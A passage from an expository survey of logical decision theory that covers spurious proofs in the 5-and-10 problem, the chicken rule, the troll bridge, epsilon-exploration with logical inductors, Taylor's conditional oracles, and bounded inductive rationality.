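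Soares and Fallenstein give a general version of this argument for a UDT agent that evaluates itself. If PA proved that the agent won't select a policy, it could also prove that selecting it leads to the best outcome. The agent would then select it, contradicting the first proof. They conclude that PA can't prove that the agent rejects any particular policy.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. When the agent checks the $10 bill first, its search can be traced in PA, which then proves A() = 10. PA can therefore also prove A() ≠ 5 and the spurious conditional A() = 5 → U() = 10. This does no harm because the agent has already stopped searching and taken the $10. The argument shows that the agent either gets the best outcome or has no spurious conditionals to find.

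The method also works in cases where CDT does badly. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's source code and can predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. Proof-based UDT first looks for a policy that leads to no loss. PA can't prove that paying leads to no loss, because the researcher would predict payment and release the virus. It can prove that refusing leads to no loss, because the researcher's copy of the program would also refuse. The agent therefore refuses, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about the environment has to take account of the copy.

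Good predictions can also hurt the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, where a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict any choice and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

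### How optimistic does the search have to be?

Benson-Tilsen's agent has no chicken rule and keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action. He assumes that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and that PA can prove each action's actual payoff. He notes that an agent in such a simple world could find the right answer by working out what other programs would get, but he studies agents that reason about their own output because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves.

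If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent keeps the first payoff it checks for that action, which is in effect a guess. Otherwise, it keeps the actual payoff.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem uses two definitions, given here without his rule for ties:

- One action dominates another if its actual payoff and its first guess are both higher than the other action's first guess.
- An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher actual payoff, and no action with a lower actual payoff dominates it.

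He proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. The table applies the theorem to several choices between two bills.

| Bills | First guess for the smaller bill | First guess for the larger bill | Does the smaller bill dominate? | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $10 | 5 | 0 | Yes, because 5 is more than 0 | $5 |
| $5 and $10 | 8 | 7 | No, because its payoff of 5 is less than 7 | $10 |
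| $50 and $100 | 8 | 7 | Yes, because 50 and 8 are both more than 7 | $50 |
| $5 and $10 | Infinite | Infinite | No, because its payoff of 5 is less than infinity | $10 |

The first row shows the familiar failure that follows from Löb's theorem. In the second and third rows, the same first guesses work for small bills but fail for larger ones.

In the last row, the infinite first guesses have the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would keep an infinite payoff for that bill. It would then take a bill with an infinite payoff, even though PA had proved that it wouldn't take that bill. This can't happen if PA is sound, so the agent keeps the actual payoffs and takes the $10.

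A corollary concerns a designer who knows which actions and payoffs are possible, but not which payoff goes with which action. According to Benson-Tilsen, this designer can guarantee the best choice only by making every first guess infinite, or equal to the highest possible payoff if there is one. To see why, suppose payoffs have no upper limit and the lowest first guess is 1,000. Another action could actually pay 2,000 and have a higher first guess, and it would then dominate the action with the lowest guess. The agent would never take the dominated action, even if it paid a million.

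The corollary applies only to this type of agent, so it doesn't show that every design needs something like the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule.

### Evaluating a program that always does the same thing

The argument that proof-based UDT succeeds applies only when the procedure evaluates itself. If PA proves that some other program won't take an action, the procedure may recommend that action, but this doesn't make the other program take it, so there is no contradiction to rule out the proof.

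Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always returns Low. The policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1. PA can prove that the program doesn't return Med, so it can prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med, although High is better.

The same thing can happen with the two bills if the procedure checks the $5 bill first. PA proves that a program that always returns 10 doesn't take the $5, so it also proves that if the program takes the $5, it gets $10. The procedure therefore recommends the $5, even though the program already takes the right bill. For a program that always returns 5, the procedure correctly recommends the $10, because PA can't prove that this program gets $10 if it takes the $5.

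One response is that a constant program has no choices, so there is no right answer to what it should do. Soares and Fallenstein take this seriously and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. But they want a definition of the best action available to any agent in any environment, and proof-based UDT doesn't provide one if its answers are reliable only for agents that are copies of it.

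### When the payoff depends on what PA can prove

Even when the procedure evaluates itself, it can give strange results for the actions it doesn't take. The explanation involves the models of PA, which are mathematical structures where all of PA's axioms are true. PA proves exactly those statements that are true in all its models. One model consists of the ordinary natural numbers. Others contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models, an extra number encodes a "proof" of something that PA doesn't prove.

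If an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10, it does so in the model with the ordinary numbers. PA can't prove A() ≠ 5, so there are also models where the agent takes the $5. In those models, the chicken rule makes it take the $5 because there is a "proof" that it doesn't. When the agent works out what would happen if it took the $5, it considers only these models. This does no harm in the ordinary choice between the bills, because the $5 bill is worth $5 in all of these models.

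Benja Fallenstein constructed a problem where it does harm. In a version with the two bills, taking the $5 bill always pays $5. Taking the $10 bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. If the agent takes the $10, PA can't have proved that it won't, assuming PA is sound, so the agent gets $10. Taking the $10 therefore seems clearly better.

The agent in Fallenstein's example uses modal UDT, a version of proof-based UDT written in provability logic, which is the logic of statements such as "PA proves P". An ordinary computer can decide which statements are theorems of this logic, so the agent doesn't need a halting oracle. Like proof-based UDT, modal UDT searches from the best outcome down and has no explicit chicken rule.

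Let T be the statement "the agent takes the $10". The agent goes wrong because PA can prove "if T, then PA proves not-T", as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if T, then PA proves not-T". The $10 pays nothing when PA proves not-T, so PA also proves that taking the $10 pays nothing.
2. Suppose the agent takes the $10. PA proves that taking the $5 pays $5, so the search would have stopped there if it had found nothing earlier. The agent must therefore have found a proof that taking the $10 pays $10 or $5.
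3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for taking the $10, so it proves not-T.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish "if T, then PA proves not-T", on the assumption that PA proves this statement. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it without the assumption.

PA can therefore prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent takes the $5, because if it took the $10, PA would have proved that it doesn't. The agent's reasoning is consistent, since every model where it takes the $10 contains a "proof" that it doesn't, and the bill is worthless there.

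A theorem guarantees that modal UDT does well on many other problems, namely those that are "provably extensional". This roughly means that PA can prove that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. For each such problem, modal UDT gets the best payoff if it reasons in a strong enough theory. These theories extend PA with axioms about consistency, such as "PA is consistent".

Fallenstein's problem is probably not provably extensional, because the payoff also depends on what PA proves about the agent. Using a stronger theory blocks this particular proof, but Fallenstein notes that one can define a similar problem for it.

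A problem designed to defeat an agent may be an unfair test of it. For any program, someone can write an "evil" problem that pays other agents for acting differently from that program and penalizes them for acting the same way. The program always loses on its own evil problem, while a very simple agent can win. Fallenstein replies that this compares the program with a different agent. It seems the same program could not have done better by returning a different action, because it would still have matched itself. In the problem with the bills, however, the agent apparently could have done better by taking the $10.

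A designer can catch some of these failures, but not all, by checking whether PA proves exactly one payoff for each action. If one action pays only if PA is consistent and the other only if PA is inconsistent, PA can't prove a payoff for either, so the designer knows there is a problem. But in Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, $5 for the smaller and nothing for the larger, so the designer gets no warning.

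### The troll bridge

In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski presents another problem for agents that avoid the usual spurious proofs. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes −10.

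The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. PA can reason about this agent as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. PA also proves that not crossing pays 0. The agent would therefore cross only if it had found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check the agent's search and prove that it does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
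4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. It would make more sense for the agent to be unsure, and it seems wrong for it to reason as if crossing the bridge could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to the agent staying off the bridge, because an agent that needs proof before it acts can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

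A commenter named Stuart pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that it is already worrying if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default. He added that the troll can adapt to a different agent by treating that agent's default as a dumb reason for crossing.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that example, a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In the bridge problem, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. Demski suggests that proof-based agents resemble EDT because both treat an action as if it were an observation, adding "I take this action" to what they know and seeing what follows.

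### A version with probabilities

Demski's second version shows that an agent that weighs risks can't always cross, even if it thinks the bridge is probably safe. The agent gives probability zero to anything that logic can refute. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, which is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. If its probability of not crossing is zero, it doesn't cross. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

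Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10. Crossing then has a lower expected utility than staying, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that it does. The agent therefore gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and stays.

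If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross because of the chicken rule, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent never makes this calculation. Demski notes that it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain the explosion would happen. He considers this an outright mistake, unlike the refusal to cross in the first version.

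Demski claims that the agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. One reader objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Critch's version of the theorem, which covers proofs of limited length, weakens this objection, but one would still need to check the argument for a particular agent and search limit.

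### Is the agent right to stay off the bridge?

Some readers defended the agent. One put its reasoning more simply: if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory such as PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so crossing would show that the bridge is about to explode. Demski agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but didn't think it was obviously right either.

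Demski compared it to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would make a mistake before the checkmate, and that she should therefore choose another move. He thinks she should work out what follows from the move before deciding that it is foolish.

The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that look attractive to bad players and are especially risky for them. Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of more mistakes to come, but he rejected the inference when the move looks foolish only because the player expects to make mistakes after it. He also said that the version with probabilities was the better test. Unlike an agent that weighs risks, an agent that needs proof has an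 independent reason to regard crossing as foolish, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Another reader argued that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, because anyone who knows its source code and sees it start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. A third reader accepted that an observer should reason this way, but thought the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed with the third reader, because an observer needs to explain an action that is already happening, while the agent is still deciding whether to take it.

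People also disagree about what counts as a dumb reason. One reader argued that if the troll blew up the bridge whenever an agent crossed even though crossing was provably bad, almost any agent would fail, however it evaluates counterfactuals. Demski replied that the troll should punish only reasoning that supporters of the agent's decision theory would themselves call bad. He acknowledged that even this is open to dispute, because some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it makes sense for the agent to believe that it controls whether PA is consistent.

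Demski describes the situation as a catch-22, because the chicken rule makes agents vulnerable to the troll, but without it they are vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. Designers could look for a different way to reject spurious proofs, or accept that no agent can handle the bridge. Demski wrote that such cases aren't a high practical priority for him, and that he uses them to test theories of counterfactuals.

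Eisenstat designed the original problem for such a test. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version in which one action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action only if PA proves that it yields 10. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that "if P, then Q" is a genuine counterfactual when its proof is much shorter than any proof of "if P, then not Q". By the same kind of reasoning as in the bridge problem, PA has a short proof that if the agent takes the second action, it gets 0. PA has no proof that if the agent takes the second action, it doesn't get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have received 0. But PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent would have received 10.

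The same post describes a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. PA can then prove, by running the agent's program to the end, that the agent doesn't take the second action, and from this it can prove any payoff for that action. Those proofs are long, while the proof that the action's payoff is 0 is still short. Judging conditionals by proof length therefore favours the wrong one here too.

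### Incomplete provers and probabilities

The chicken rule also depends on the agent finding every consequence of what it can prove, which a real theorem prover doesn't do. Garrabrant gave the example of a prover that never proves "I take the $5" but does prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The chicken rule checks for a particular statement, so it may miss the longer one, which the agent can still use to complete a spurious proof.

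A designer could instead tell the agent to ignore any proof about its own action. Garrabrant objected that the same information can reach the agent in another form. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing unless they take the same bill. The agent may ignore a proof that it takes the $5 but accept a proof that its twin does, which implies that taking the $10 would get it nothing. If it also proves that the twins always match, it reaches conflicting conclusions about what taking the $10 would get it. An agent that takes the $5 by default when its proofs conflict will then take the $5, and so will its twin, which makes the proof about the twin self-fulfilling.

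Benson-Tilsen points out a different difficulty for versions of UDT that use probabilities. These agents condition on the statement that their algorithm follows a particular policy, so a policy they can rule out has probability zero. The obvious repair is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. He warns that in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to logical statements, this repair may give the action only an infinitesimal probability. The agent could then divide by the probability, but its score for the action would still depend on which outcomes it had paired with that infinitesimal.

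More recent work has also moved from proofs to probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, which bears on Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent would delete its own chicken rule. Earlier research considered agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. The paper sketches some basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

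## Does giving every action some probability solve the problem?

An agent that gives every action a positive probability never has to divide by zero when it computes P(o|a). It can do this by being uncertain about what it will do, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents are when they include a hypothesis on which everything happens at random. It can also sometimes act at random, like the version of Self-AIXI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. These two methods can give very different values of P(o|a) for an action the agent rarely takes.

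### The cosmic ray

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They say the agent has made a mistake if this reasoning is itself why it always goes left.

The same thing can happen with a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent expects to take the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages it, which has a probability of one in a million. A damaged agent takes the $10 and then needs repairs that cost $8. The probability of damage, given that the agent takes the $10, is

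0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1.

The $10 therefore scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the $5 scores 5, so the agent takes the $5. Its forecasts are correct, since it takes the $10 only when damaged and then ends up with $2. But if it had taken the $10 while undamaged, it would have kept all $10.

Soares and Fallenstein give a similar case, in which an agent that conditions on taking the best action would pay a significant sum to be reset, because it infers that a cosmic ray has hit it. They conclude that undefined probabilities are only part of the difficulty with EDT. Even when P(o|a) is defined, it can reflect what would cause the agent to take the action rather than what would happen if the agent chose it.

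Making the action more probable helps only if it also changes the likely explanation for the action. Suppose the agent's arm might also slip and take the $10 harmlessly. If the probability of a slip is one in ten million, the probability of damage given that the agent takes the $10 is 10/11, and taking the $10 scores about 2.7. If the probability of a slip is three in a million, the probability of damage falls to 1/4, so taking the $10 scores 8 and the agent takes it. The choice depends on the ratio between the probabilities of a slip and of damage, even though both are tiny, as it does for trembles in game theory.

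Suppose the agent actually takes the $10 at random in 1% of its choices. Nearly all the times it takes the $10 are then harmless, so the probability of damage given the $10 falls to about 0.0001 and the $10 scores about 9.999. A designer could get the same score by making the agent believe it has a 1% chance of slipping, but the belief would be false. Garrabrant made this objection in the thread under his post with abramdemski, where he distinguished a grain of uncertainty from a grain of exploration and said that uncertainty without exploration would not be justified.

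### Epsilon-exploration

In epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. Garrabrant used it in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* to fix an agent that learns from experience but still settles on the $5.

The agent makes the same choice repeatedly and gets its forecasts from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about programs that nobody has run yet. The algorithm works like a market in which traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Each time, the agent calculates its expected utility conditional on taking the $5 and conditional on taking the $10, then takes the bill with the higher expected utility.

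Garrabrant shows that one trader can keep this agent taking the $5 forever. The trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, which is true, and that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. Because the agent takes the $5, the bets about the $10 are void and the trader gets its money back. It can then make the same bets in the next round, and no other trader is rich enough to move the prices much.

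A reader, William_S, asked whether each decision could instead start with bets in the market that keep every action's probability above ε. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not cost the trader anything. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10, and a positive market probability of that action is not enough.

Garrabrant's repaired agent follows three rules in order:

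1. If its probability of taking the $5 is below ε, it takes the $5.
2. If its probability of taking the $10 is below ε, it takes the $10.
3. Otherwise, it takes the bill with the higher expected utility.

The agent can explore without a source of randomness. If the inductor became too confident that the agent would take the $5 in particular rounds, the agent would take the $10 in those rounds and prove the inductor wrong. The best the inductor can do is give the exploratory action a probability of about ε. Each time the agent explores by taking the $10, it gets $10, and the trader who bet that it would get nothing loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 in all but at most a fraction ε of rounds.

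Exploration does little harm when the stakes are small. If ε is 0.01, an agent that makes 1,000 choices loses about $50 by sometimes taking the $5 to explore, while an agent stuck on the $5 loses $5,000. Exploration is much more dangerous when a single action can do permanent harm. An agent with a 0.001 chance of permanently shutting itself down at each decision has about a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 decisions.

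Demski and Garrabrant add that exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Suppose a designer makes the agent take the $10 in every hundredth round. The agent could learn that taking the $10 yields $10 in those rounds and still believe that taking it yields nothing in the other ninety-nine. No observation would contradict this belief, because the agent never takes the $10 in the other rounds. If the agent can't distinguish the rounds in advance, it has to apply what it learned by exploring to its ordinary choices.

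### The security guard

An agent that tries an action unpredictably may learn something that would be false if the action were its settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an epsilon-exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even if they could get away with it.

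Suppose the job pays $100 a night and a guard can steal goods worth $50. If a normally honest agent steals once at random, the interviewer could not have predicted the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, and so still hires the agent. The agent gets $150 that night, learns that stealing pays $50 more than honesty, and adopts stealing as its policy. The interviewer can predict this policy, so the agent doesn't get the job and earns nothing.

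In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that the inductor gave to the agent taking the $5. (He divides the total by 1,000 to keep the numbers small.) With ε at 0.01, an agent that nearly always takes the $5 usually gets $5 + $99 = $104, while one that nearly always takes the $10 usually gets $10 + $1 = $11.

The exploring agent ends up with the $11. When it explores, the inductor has already fixed its probability p and cannot detect the exploration. Taking the $5 pays 5 + 100p and taking the $10 pays 10 + 100p, so the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and p falls to about 0.01, but no single exploratory choice shows the agent that its policy caused p to fall.

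The result changes if a much more powerful predictor can foresee the exploration. An exploratory $5 then pays about $105 and an exploratory $10 pays about $10, so the agent learns from experience to prefer the $5. The agent must be unable to predict its own exploration, but in this kind of problem it learns the wrong lesson if the predictor also fails to foresee it.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result about value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how much each action is worth. In settings like Newcomb's problem, where the environment can respond to the system's policy, such a system can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the system has that policy. In Garrabrant's problem, always taking the $5 is not ratifiable, because once the inductor expects the agent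 to take the $5, the agent could get $5 more by taking the $10.

### Infinitesimal exploration

Gurkenglas, commenting on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, suggested that an agent could explore with infinitesimal probability. The agent would keep the benefits of exploration without ever having to take the bad action.

In this proposal, the agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, and p can never be exactly 0 or 1. The agent assumes that its expected payoff is a linear function of p and looks for a proof of which function it is. Suppose it finds the spurious proof that the $5 pays $5 and the $10 pays nothing. It then makes p as small as it can, which is ε, and expects

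(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε.

But the $10 bill really pays $10, so its expected payoff is

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε.

The spurious statement is now false, if only by an infinitesimal amount. The agent's response to the proof no longer makes the statement true, so Löb's theorem doesn't imply that the proof exists.

In his first reply, Garrabrant treated ε as an ordinary small number and warned that the agent would eventually do something irreversible while exploring. He suggested that an agent with a source of randomness could instead simulate worlds where the randomness came out differently, and learn from them. This works only if the environment does not also respond to what the agent does in the simulated worlds. Gurkenglas answered that ε was a true infinitesimal, and that events with this probability never happen but are kept in the calculation to prevent division by zero.

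Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an infinite sequence of private random bits and telling it to explore if they are all 0. The designer also has to promise that the bits affect nothing else in the world. The agent can then ask whether it is better to explore and take the $5 or to explore and take the $10. Garrabrant said this amounts to giving the agent a causal counterfactual, and that a true source of randomness lets a designer implement CDT.

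His comparison also clarifies what the agent should condition on. If it conditions only on taking the $10, infinitesimal exploration doesn't solve the cosmic ray problem, because the ray's one-in-a-million probability is infinitely larger than ε, so damage remains the likely explanation for taking the $10. If it conditions on exploring and taking the $10, damage no longer affects the score, but the agent then evaluates a choice unconnected to anything that could predict it.

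#### Matching pennies

Garrabrant next objected to the assumption that the payoff is linear in p. In matching pennies, the agent and its opponent, Omega, each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. Omega can predict the probability p that the agent picks heads, but not which side the agent will pick. Omega picks heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise.

The agent's chance of winning is p when p is below 1/2, and 1 − p otherwise. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. If the agent assumed that its chance of winning varied linearly between p = 0 and p = 1, it would conclude that it could not win with any choice of p.

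Gurkenglas proposed treating every possible value of p as a separate action and assuming linearity only over random mixtures of these actions. The agent can then find that p = 1/2 is best. Garrabrant agreed that this was the right way to think about matching pennies, but said that the agent had not discovered where its payoff was linear. Someone had to know which facts would depend on p. That requires knowing how far the agent's choice controls Omega's prediction, which is the original question about counterfactuals.

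#### The twins again

Garrabrant then raised the case of the twins who get nothing unless they take the same bill, and whose conflicting proofs lead both to take the $5. In Gurkenglas's model, where p is the probability of taking the $10, the proof that the twins always match implies an expected payoff of 5 + 5p, and the proof that the other twin takes the $5 implies 5 − 5p.

Gurkenglas denied that either fact about the twin would be provable, because each agent has its own infinitesimal chance of exploring. If both intend to take the $10, they match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and each expects

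(1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5,

which is infinitesimally close to $10. This calculation assumes that the twin intends to take the $10 whenever the agent does. If the agent instead holds the twin's intention fixed at the $5, the two match only when exactly one of them explores. Intending to take the $10 is then worth 15ε(1 − ε), which is almost nothing. Infinitesimal exploration makes both calculations possible, but the agent still needs a reason to use the first.

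### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor found a way to use randomised behaviour in the theory without making the agent's final choice random. She observes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that an evidential agent stuck on taking the $5 is extremely unstable, because if it gave taking the $10 any positive probability, its conditional expectation for the $10 would be exactly right.

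Her agent, COEDT, consults a conditional oracle, a hypothetical device that compares two conditional probabilities. In her version of the choice, the better bill gives utility 1 and the other gives 0. The agent asks whether it is more likely to get utility 1 given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5. Multiplying out the fractions turns this into a comparison between

P(gets 1 and takes $10) × P(takes $5)

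and

P(gets 1 and takes $5) × P(takes $10).

If the agent is certain to take the $5, both products are 0 and the oracle may give either answer. If it takes the $10 with probability δ, the first product is δ(1 − δ) and the second is 0. The oracle must then favour the $10, however small δ is.

Taylor turns this into a general method with a series of definitions:

- A conditional oracle gives a yes-or-no answer to every such question about a finite set of programs. The programs may themselves consult the oracle.
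- A conditional oracle distribution assigns probabilities to the possible oracles. It is "fully mixed" if every possible oracle has a positive probability.
- A distribution Q "weakly leads to" Q′ if the oracles in Q′ correctly answer every question about how the programs behave under Q. When the two sides of a comparison are equal, any answer is allowed.
- Q "leads to" Q′ if there are fully mixed distributions that get closer and closer to Q, and the distributions they weakly lead to get closer and closer to Q′. An average of several such limits also counts.
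- Q is "reflective" if it leads to itself.

For a fully mixed distribution, leading to Q′ and weakly leading to Q′ are the same. For any other distribution, leading to Q′ is at least as strict as weakly leading to it, because answers about events of probability zero must be limits of answers about events of positive probability. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria.

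Her main result is that COEDT takes the $10 with probability 1 under every reflective distribution. Under each fully mixed distribution near the reflective one, the agent sometimes takes each bill, so the correct answer to its question is that the $10 is better. An agent with that answer takes the $10. Since this holds for each fully mixed distribution in the sequence approaching the reflective one, it also holds in the limit.

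Taylor compares the method to trembling-hand perfection. COEDT loses nothing by exploring, because the random choices occur only in the approximations. Its conditionals are about distributions that are very close to the real one but not quite reflective, so in them the agent's beliefs about itself are slightly wrong.

#### Three actions

The method is less reliable when there are more than two actions. Taylor splits such a choice into a series of two-way choices, each with its own copy of the agent. She proves that this works for one problem with three bills, but according to a later edit to her post, it sometimes fails.

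Suppose the options are $0, $5 and $10. The first copy either takes the $0 or passes the choice on, and the second copy chooses between the other two. The copies consult the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated. In one of the approximations, the second copy might pick the $10 with probability 0.001, and the first copy might take the $0 in 90% of those cases. Given that the second copy picks the $10, the expected payoff is 0.1 × $10 = $1. Picking the $5 has an expected payoff of about $5, so the second copy picks the $5.

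This comparison stays the same as the probability of the first copy's mistake shrinks to zero. The agent then ends up with $5 because of a mistake that never happens, much as a game can have an equilibrium that depends on an irrational threat.

COEDT also allows more than one equilibrium when several such agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible. Taylor leaves open whether a problem like the troll bridge would defeat the method, and whether it can be combined with an account of logical uncertainty.

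### Testing claims about untried actions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces random exploration with a rule about which claims an agent has to test. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates that option's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent doesn't take.

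The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets these conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. The sum of reward minus promise over those tests must fall towards minus infinity as the rejections continue.

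Suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Every test of the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" yields 1, so the hypothesis's record never falls below 0. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's own estimate must be 1 in all the remaining rounds. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must also be 1, which requires taking the $10 almost all the time.

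The rich trader in Garrabrant's market could claim that the $10 pays nothing without ever being tested. Here a pessimistic claim about the $10 can't avoid testing, because the agent needs evidence to reject the optimistic claim.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by describing an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the $5 loses 0.5 each time it wins and runs out of money, while one that promises 1 for the $10 breaks even and can keep winning. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so it can always afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's estimates are not too high in the long run.

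The theory also covers a choice that no logically omniscient expected-utility maximizer can make consistently. The first option gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. If a deterministic agent knew the value of both options, the one it was not going to take would always be worth more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent tests it.

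Under many theories of learning, this agent's regret is a fault, because in every round the option it rejected would supposedly have given twice the reward it received. An agent can keep its regret low here only by choosing at random in a way the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires such randomization, partly because an agent may have to accept lower actual rewards to reduce its regret.

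The tests need not be random, so a predictor may be able to foresee them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT recommends. By contrast, Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to take the $10 because its predictor could not foresee the exploration.

The guarantees concern averages over an infinite series of decisions, not what the agent does in any particular round. The agent also considers only its current reward and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. Irreversible actions are as troublesome here as under epsilon-exploration. If some hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for a dangerous action, the agent has to keep testing that hypothesis.

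### A Dutch book against differing estimates

Demski has used Dutch books to argue that an agent's causal and evidential estimates of an action should agree if the action has positive probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss.

Suppose an agent will take the $10 with probability 0.1. Its causal estimate of the payoff is $10. Its conditional expectation is only $2, because it thinks that taking the $10 would be a sign of costly damage. A bookmaker who knows both figures can exploit the difference as follows:

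1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $10 minus the agent's actual payoff if the agent takes the $10, and nothing otherwise. The agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities to value the ticket at 0.1 × (10 − 2) = $0.80, so it is happy to pay $0.40.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $0.20. If the agent considers taking the $10, it now uses its causal estimate, and the ticket is worth 10 − 10 = 0. If it considers taking the $5, the ticket is void. It sells in either case.

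The agent has lost $0.20 whichever bill it takes. If its conditional expectation were higher than its causal estimate, the bookmaker could sell it the opposite bet.

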